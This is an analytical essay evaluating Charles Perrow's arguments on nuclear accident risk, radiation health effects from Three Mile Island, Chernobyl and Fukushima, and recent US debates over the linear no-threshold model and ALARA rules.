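Calling nuclear accidents inevitable does not specify how soon one will happen. Perrow wrote in 2012 that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By his own later account, neither was a normal accident, so his forecast came true for reasons other than his theory.

Official calculations predict that such accidents will be much rarer. They combine the failure rates of individual parts to estimate how often the whole plant will fail, a method that the American regulator's 1975 reactor safety study made standard. Downer reports that a widely cited estimate before 2011 was one severe accident per 100,000 years of operation for each reactor. Areva, a French manufacturer, calculated one case of core damage per 1.6 million years for its new EPR design. Downer took Areva's figure from the physicist M. V. Ramana,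 who argued in 2011 that nuclear disasters happen far more often than these calculations predict.

A rough check supports Ramana. By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At the calculated rate of one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents was 0.145. Three major accidents had melted or destroyed reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one accident. If accidents happen independently at that rate, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 2,200. If Chernobyl is excluded because its Soviet design was so different, the chance of two or more is still only about 1 in 100.

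| Basis for the rate | Reactor-years per accident | Average wait with 440 reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areva's calculation for the EPR | 1,600,000 | about 3,600 years |
| Common figure before 2011 | 100,000 | about 230 years |
| Record to March 2011 | about 4,800 | about 11 years |
| Record to the end of 2024 | about 6,700 | about 15 years |

Three accidents are too few for a precise rate. The record to March 2011 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about one accident per 1,700 reactor-years to one per 23,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than four times the common figure. The record also mixes old plants with new ones, so it may overstate the danger of a reactor built today.

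In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017) used many more events by including smaller ones and ranking them by cost. They found that events costing more than 20 million dollars had become rarer, especially after Chernobyl, and had levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year worldwide. But a few disasters accounted for most of the total cost. They therefore estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. The industry may therefore have become better at preventing ordinary accidents without eliminating the risk of the most costly ones.

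Downer wanted to know why official calculations kept their authority after Fukushima. He found four common defences and answered each:

- The plant performed as its designers intended, and the tsunami was simply larger than they had planned for. Downer replies that deciding how large a wave to plan for is part of the assessment.
- Japan's old reactors and lax regulators were not typical. But 23 American plants used the same General Electric design, and regulators in several countries had approved it.
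- The calculations were sound, but people broke the rules. Downer considers rule-breaking a normal part of running a plant.
- Experts have now found and corrected the errors. Downer accepts that assessments improve, but nobody can know how many errors remain.

His most important point is that a risk calculation may be wrong altogether. Suppose a study puts the yearly risk of a meltdown at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that it missed something and the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then (0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.001), or about 1 in 91,000. That is about eleven times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The aviation industry found its mistakes through thousands of accidents over billions of flights, and nobody would accept finding nuclear power's mistakes that way.

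Downer thanks Perrow for advice on the paper, so he is not an independent source. His scepticism also applies to Perrow's conclusion. If experts cannot reliably calculate the risk of a meltdown, Perrow could not know that it was too high. The accident record is a better basis for concern, and it suggests that the risk is far from negligible but could still be worth taking.

### Whether abandonment follows

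Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what would replace the reactors. Boisvert attacked Perrow on this point in *Fear and Time*, a 2015 essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power. He accused Perrow of quoting with approval the speculation that radiation from Fukushima's fuel pools could "destroy the world environment and our civilization". He argued that people who treat a risk as infinite can no longer compare it with anything else, and so overlook less dramatic dangers that kill far more people.

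His main evidence was a 2013 study by Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen. They multiplied the electricity that nuclear plants had produced by the air pollution death rates of the fossil fuels, mostly coal, that would otherwise have produced it. They estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, or about 47,000 a year. If a severe accident happened every 11 years, each one would have to kill about half a million people to cancel that out.

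Perrow had not always ignored the alternatives. In *Normal Accidents*, according to the Ohio University review, he charted technologies by their catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. He put nuclear power among the technologies to abandon because it had high catastrophic potential and, he believed, cheap alternatives. But the chart left out most of the harm from coal because Perrow was writing about accidents, and smoke from coal plants kills people gradually during normal operation.

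Perrow treated catastrophes differently because they can destroy communities. He argued that fifty deaths in a town of a hundred destroy the town, while fifty road deaths across a state leave every community standing. Fukushima emptied whole towns, though most of their residents survived. Many people would agree that destroying a town is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, but Perrow never said how much worse, and it would have to be very much worse to outweigh 47,000 deaths a year.

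Perrow's case is stronger if coal does not replace nuclear power. *Avoiding the Next Catastrophe* (2017), a blog post, quotes a passage in which he proposed phasing out American nuclear plants "in a decade or so" through conservation, alternative energy and cleaner fossil-fuel plants. Hansen and Kharecha's figure covers a period when coal was the main alternative. Replacing a reactor with wind and solar power would cause very few of those pollution deaths, so a much smaller risk of disaster could justify closing it.

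## Perrow's charge of nuclear denial

Any comparison of nuclear power with its alternatives depends on how many people radiation kills, and Perrow did not trust the official figures. In *Nuclear denial*, he argued that governments and the industry had responded to radiation harm in the same way from 1945 to Fukushima. In his account, they first denied any harm, then blamed stress or unhealthy living when people fell ill. Later they conceded that radiation might do some harm but called it too small to measure, which removed the reason to study the people exposed.

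Perrow's evidence is strongest for the early Cold War. In 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that low-level radiation exposure could continue "indefinitely without any detectable bodily change". The Soviet Union hid a huge explosion at a plutonium plant near Chelyabinsk in 1957, and the CIA knew about it but also kept quiet. But Perrow was wrong to claim that the Windscale reactor fire in England that year was not made public. The government destroyed milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres within weeks, although it withheld the full inquiry report for three decades.

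Perrow also thought that experts could hide a risk by how they expressed it. In 1956, a National Academy of Sciences committee had to reconcile geneticists, who held that every dose did harm, with atomic scientists, who thought low doses harmless. In its report, the committee accepted the geneticists' view but expressed the damage as a rate across the whole population. One member of the research team pointed out that a rise from 20 to 22 handicapped children per 1,000 births sounds slight, but could mean 300,000 more handicapped children per generation in the United States. These figures don't quite match, since 2 per 1,000 comes to 300,000 only after 150 million births, or more than 35 years of births at the 1950s rate. The objection is still a good one, although studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have not found the inherited damage that the geneticists feared.

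### Three Mile Island and the uses of doubt

After the Three Mile Island accident, a Columbia University team found increases in some cancers near the plant. The team thought the reported radiation was too low to have caused them and suggested stress instead. Lawyers for residents suing the utility then helped pay for a new analysis by Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina. Wing's team found that cancer rose with the estimated dose, most steeply for leukemia. The judge was unconvinced and cited the "paucity of proof". A University of Pittsburgh team later followed residents to 1998 and found slight increases in cancer deaths, but "no consistent evidence" of a significant effect.

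The main disagreement was about how much radiation had escaped. Official estimates put the average dose to people living nearby at about 0.01 millisieverts (mSv). Perrow put the worldwide average from all sources at about 3 mSv a year. A dose of 0.01 mSv could not visibly raise cancer rates under any standard model. But researchers cannot use a disputed dose estimate to rule out radiation as a cause of cancer. Perrow was right about that, and right that the studies left out people who had moved away and could only roughly estimate the plume's path. Those weaknesses also affect Wing's result.

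Perrow described the episode with the sociologist Linsey McGoey's phrase "the mobilization of ambiguity". A company or government that does this only has to keep another explanation plausible, not prove that radiation is harmless. This is easy because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other and may take decades to appear.

The charge does not fit everyone involved, though. Jan Beyea, a physicist who worked on the Columbia study, later defended the view that even low doses carry a risk in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle* (Beyea 2012). Perrow cited Beyea's work for an estimate that Fukushima would cause 1,000 or more cancer deaths.

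### Counting the deaths from Chernobyl

Perrow reported estimates of Chernobyl's death toll that ranged from 4,000, the usual figure from United Nations agencies, to 200,000 from Greenpeace and 985,000 from the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and his colleagues. Estimates from the World Health Organization, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and Ian Fairlie and David Sumner fall in between. The range is wide partly because the estimates cover different groups of people.

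| Estimated deaths | Source | People and period covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | UN agencies | about 600,000 of the most exposed people, over their lifetimes |
| 9,000 | WHO | the same people plus several million in less contaminated areas |
| 16,000 | International Agency for Research on Cancer | Europe, to 2065 |
| 30,000 to 60,000 | Fairlie and Sumner | the whole world |
| 200,000 | Greenpeace | Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, 1990 to 2004 |
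| 985,000 | Yablokov and colleagues | the whole world, 1986 to 2004 |

The first four estimates use much the same method. Researchers estimate people's doses and apply the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. The estimates differ mainly because some include more people with small doses than others do.

Yablokov and his colleagues instead compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, attributed the difference to Chernobyl and extrapolated the result to the rest of the world. Critics such as Mikhail Balonov, a radiation scientist who had worked on the UN assessment, objected that this method ignores radiation doses and other causes of death. The New York Academy of Sciences, which published the English translation, later said that nobody had formally peer-reviewed it. Perrow called the estimate "very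 controversial" but did not explain why.

He also treated the sharp fall in life expectancy in the polluted areas as a sign of radiation damage, and regarded alcohol and tobacco as an excuse. But male life expectancy fell by about six years across the whole of Russia between 1990 and 1994, including in regions thousands of kilometres from Chernobyl. The economy was collapsing and people were drinking more, so lifestyle was probably the better explanation for most of the decline.

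Perrow's claim that Soviet officials suppressed medical studies and told doctors not to record leukemia is better supported. The accident did some harm that nobody now seriously disputes. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 emergency workers in 1986. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk, and 15 of these patients had died.

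### Why a real effect can be invisible

Suppose an accident exposes 2 million people, roughly the population of Fukushima Prefecture, and 40 percent of them would get cancer at some point anyway. The expected number of cases is 800,000. Chance makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of √(2,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 690. If radiation causes 1,000 extra cases, the total rises by about 1.4 standard deviations. Chance would produce a rise at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

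In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows the expected number exactly. If changes in smoking or diet raised the underlying rate from 40 to 40.2 percent, they would add 4,000 cases, four times as many as the radiation. Radiation adds a risk of only 1 in 2,000 for each person in this example. Beyea calls it a paradox of the debate that a risk can be minor for an individual while the total number of cancers is a major concern.

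Perrow was surprised that respected scientists would pass up the chance to test whether low doses do harm. John Boice, who headed the American council on radiation protection, had said that studies at Fukushima had no chance of success because "the doses are just too low". For cancer as a whole, the arithmetic supports Boice. A study that cannot distinguish 1,000 extra cases from none does not test whether low doses cause cancer, and officials could easily quote its negative result as proof of safety.

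Radiation's effect is easier to detect in rare diseases. If doctors expect 10 cases and radiation adds 30, the total is more than nine standard deviations above the expected number. Childhood thyroid cancer is rare, so doctors could see its rise after Chernobyl, and they had good reason to examine children after Fukushima.

### Fukushima's health effects

Perrow's estimates of deaths from Fukushima ranged from zero to 3,000. He attributed the zero to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, but he quoted only its statement that nobody was likely to be able to attribute future illness to the accident. That could be true even if the accident caused hundreds of deaths. The physicist Frank von Hippel first estimated 1,000 deaths by scaling down the figure of 16,000 for Chernobyl, and later estimates ranged from 1,000 to 3,000. The UN committee advises against predicting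 deaths by multiplying very low doses by large populations, so the dispute is partly about whether such calculations are meaningful.

The committee drew on many more measurements for its 2020/2021 report than were available in 2013. It estimated that the average first-year dose was below 10 mSv even in the evacuated towns and villages. It found no documented health effects among residents that were directly attributable to radiation, and expected any future increase in cancer to be too small to discern. In 2018, Japan's labour ministry accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.

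Some of Perrow's most alarming figures reflected how contaminated a place was more than how much radiation its residents received. He cited a Japanese ministry's estimate that a child in the village of Iitate who spent eight hours a day outdoors would receive 148 mSv in a year. The government should have acted sooner, but it ordered Iitate to evacuate in April 2011, so children there did not receive a full year's dose. Perrow also left out a finding in WHO's 2013 assessment that is hard to describe as denial. WHO estimated that girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected area faced a lifetime thyroid cancer risk of about 1.25 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

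Perrow emphasised the thyroid examinations of children in Fukushima. By March 2013, ultrasound scans of 133,000 children there had found small cysts or lumps in 41 percent, which he presumed radioactive iodine had caused. But Japan's environment ministry scanned 4,365 children in Aomori, Yamanashi and Nagasaki prefectures and found them in about 57 percent. Perrow mentioned this comparison, which he wrongly attributed to the defence ministry, and repeated the objection that radiation would not have stopped at Fukushima's border. However, Nagasaki is about 1,000 kilometres away and received almost no fallout from the plant, and small cysts are common in healthy children.

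The cancers are harder to dismiss. The first round of screening covered about 300,000 young people and found 116 confirmed or suspected cases, and the total rose above 300 in later rounds. In 2015, Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues at Okayama University calculated that the rate was about 30 times the national rate and argued that screening could not explain such a large excess.

Most experts, including the UN committee, think screening explains the high rate of thyroid cancer found after Fukushima. Sensitive scans find tiny cancers that might never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis. When thyroid screening became common in South Korea, diagnoses rose about fifteenfold while deaths from the disease did not rise. Thyroid doses at Fukushima were also far lower than among Chernobyl evacuees, and the first cases were mostly in teenagers rather than in the youngest children, who are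 the most sensitive to radiation. Perrow was right to ask for an unexposed comparison group, but the one in the three prefectures was too small to settle the matter. At Fukushima's rate, it should have contained about 1.7 cancers, and follow-up found one.

Perrow did not consider that screening can also do harm. Some children may have had unnecessary surgery. In 2018 an expert group convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer advised against screening whole populations for thyroid cancer after nuclear accidents.

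### Evidence on low doses

Perrow overstated the evidence when he wrote that by 2005 it was clear that any dose of radiation was harmful. *The linear no-threshold theory* (Alemayehu and Cochran, 2016) defends the model but quotes the National Academy's more cautious wording from 2006, that the balance of evidence "tends to weigh in favor" of a proportional relationship.

Later evidence has given Perrow's position more support. The INWORKS study combined the records of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers had measured their doses over many years. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported that deaths from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray, which for this kind of radiation is about 1,000 mSv. Among workers with less than about 100 mSv, the estimated increase per unit of dose was roughly twice as large, though less precise. The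 researchers lacked full data on smoking, but leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference.

Beyea had already pointed to a similar result among villagers along the Techa River, where a Soviet weapons complex dumped radioactive waste. These studies make it harder to claim that doses below 100 mSv are harmless. At the rates found in INWORKS, a dose of 10 mSv would raise cancer deaths by only about 0.5 to 1 percent, which helps explain why nobody can see an effect at Fukushima.

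The evidence on plants in normal operation is much less clear. A 2007 German study found that young children living within 5 kilometres of a nuclear plant were more than twice as likely to get leukemia as those farther away. The result remains unexplained. The researchers could not identify a cause because the plants released so little radiation. Perrow ridiculed this reasoning, but it is sensible because natural radiation varies from place to place by far more than the plants add, and childhood leukemia rates do not double and halve with it.

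Perrow's weakest evidence came from Joseph Mangano, an anti-nuclear researcher. Mangano and colleagues reported in 2002 that infant deaths fell downwind of eight American nuclear plants within two years of their closing. Infant mortality was falling nationwide anyway, and strontium-90 in milk was declining as fallout from bomb tests faded. Perrow also cited Mangano and Janette Sherman as finding unusual cysts and growths in children on the American West Coast, but their 2013 study seems to have been about underactive thyroids in newborns. In 2011, they had linked Fukushima to a rise in infant deaths in the American Northwest, but Michael Moyer of *Scientific American* showed that the rise depended on which weeks they chose to compare.

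### The fuel pool at unit 4

In *Fukushima Forever*, Perrow warned that the fuel pool high in unit 4 might collapse in a storm or an earthquake, or that workers might cause a disaster while emptying it. If any two of its 1,535 rods touched, he wrote, they could start an uncontrollable nuclear reaction. Tokyo would then have to evacuate, nobody could keep cooling the 6,375 rods in a larger pool nearby, and "all of humanity will be threatened, for thousands of years".

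Tepco began removing the fuel in November 2013, the month after this version of the essay appeared, and finished in December 2014 without a serious release of radiation. That does not prove the operation was safe, but Perrow got the physics wrong. The "rods" were assemblies, each containing dozens of rods, and two assemblies touching cannot sustain a chain reaction. Fuel that loses its cooling overheats from radioactive decay and does not start to fission. By late 2013 the fuel had been out of the reactor for about three years and was producing much less heat.

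The pool had been a serious danger in March 2011. Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, drew up a worst case for the prime minister in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have to leave. A 2016 report by the American National Academies found that the water had fallen close to the top of the fuel, and that water leaking into the pool from the flooded reactor well next to it had helped keep the fuel covered.

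Downer discusses the threat to Tokyo in *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014) and considers it the accident's clearest lesson about how bad a nuclear disaster could be. He is right that it belongs in any assessment of the risk, although he wrongly treats the explosion at unit 4 as evidence of a fire starting in the pool. Losing Tokyo was a fair worst case for possibilistic thinking in 2011. A threat to all of humanity was never physically plausible, and Boisvert had good reason to object to such claims.

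### Denial or honest uncertainty

Downer agrees with Perrow that officials have been far too reassuring, but he doubts that deception is usually the reason. Tobacco companies denied in public what they accepted in private, but "nuclear engineering is manifestly not tobacco science", Downer writes. Researchers who estimate a death toll have to choose between theories of how radiation affects the body and between estimates of how much escaped, and decide whether a stillbirth counts as a death. Honest experts can choose differently and reach very different totals.

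Downer's account of the Fukushima assessments is better than Perrow's, because Perrow produced no evidence that their authors privately believed in a higher toll. Scientists who call an effect undetectable may just be describing the limits of a study. But Downer goes too far when he treats the whole range of Chernobyl estimates as a matter of interpretation, because a method that ignores doses is worse than one that uses them. His stronger complaint is that officials present uncertain estimates as settled facts. He also argues that focusing on deaths itself minimizes the accident, since Japan had allocated more than 8 trillion yen to the clean-up by November 2013.

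The evacuation complicates Perrow's charge further. Authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, mostly among older people, many of them evacuees. That is within the range of 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths that Perrow cited, so stress and dislocation did serious harm and were not just an excuse. Perrow rightly accepted that such deaths must count against nuclear power. But they also mean that exaggerating the danger of radiation can kill people, if it leads officials to move frail patients in a hurry or keep towns empty longer than necessary. Some evacuation was still justified, because nobody knew in March 2011 how much more radiation would escape.

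### The American radiation rules

The argument over low doses is now affecting American regulation. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, plants and hospitals already within the legal dose limits must still make reasonable efforts to reduce exposure. According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order claimed that both the model and the rule lacked a sound scientific basis.

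In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the model but proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA. It found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no alternative model ready for use. It described detecting cancers from very low doses as a "signal-to-noise problem" and noted that the margin of error includes zero harm. It argued that licensees had come to reduce doses whenever they could, whether or not the benefit justified the cost.

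The yearly limits would stay at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, though operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that operators would not have to reduce public doses already below 0.25 mSv a year. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 0.03 mSv. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that the "reasonable" part of ALARA had got lost in practice. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, doubted that doses would stay as low without pressure from the regulator. Richardson objected to the existing worker limit because the linear model implies that someone who received 50 mSv every year of a career would have a 20 percent added lifetime risk of cancer.

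Perrow would probably have recognized the argument that a harm too small to measure does not justify much protection. But the regulator's example of a reasonable cost assumes that low doses do harm. Under it, operators would spend up to 5,200 dollars to avoid each person-rem, which is 10 mSv to one person. The agency also estimates that 1 mSv a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 percent. Over 70 years that is 7 rem for an added risk of 0.35 percentage points, or 0.05 points per rem, so the agency is valuing each avoided death at about 10 million dollars, which it would have no reason to do if it denied the harm. The exemption below 0.25 mSv is harder to defend, because tiny doses to many people can still add up to a few deaths.

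The timing supports Perrow's suspicion of politics more than the science does. In 2021, the same regulator rejected petitions to abandon the linear model and ALARA, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures. The regulator says the scientific case for the model still holds, but it changed its policy after a presidential order meant to speed up reactor construction. The whole industry would gain only about $9.5 million a year. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, and *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the regulator expected to finish its own rule in the coming months.
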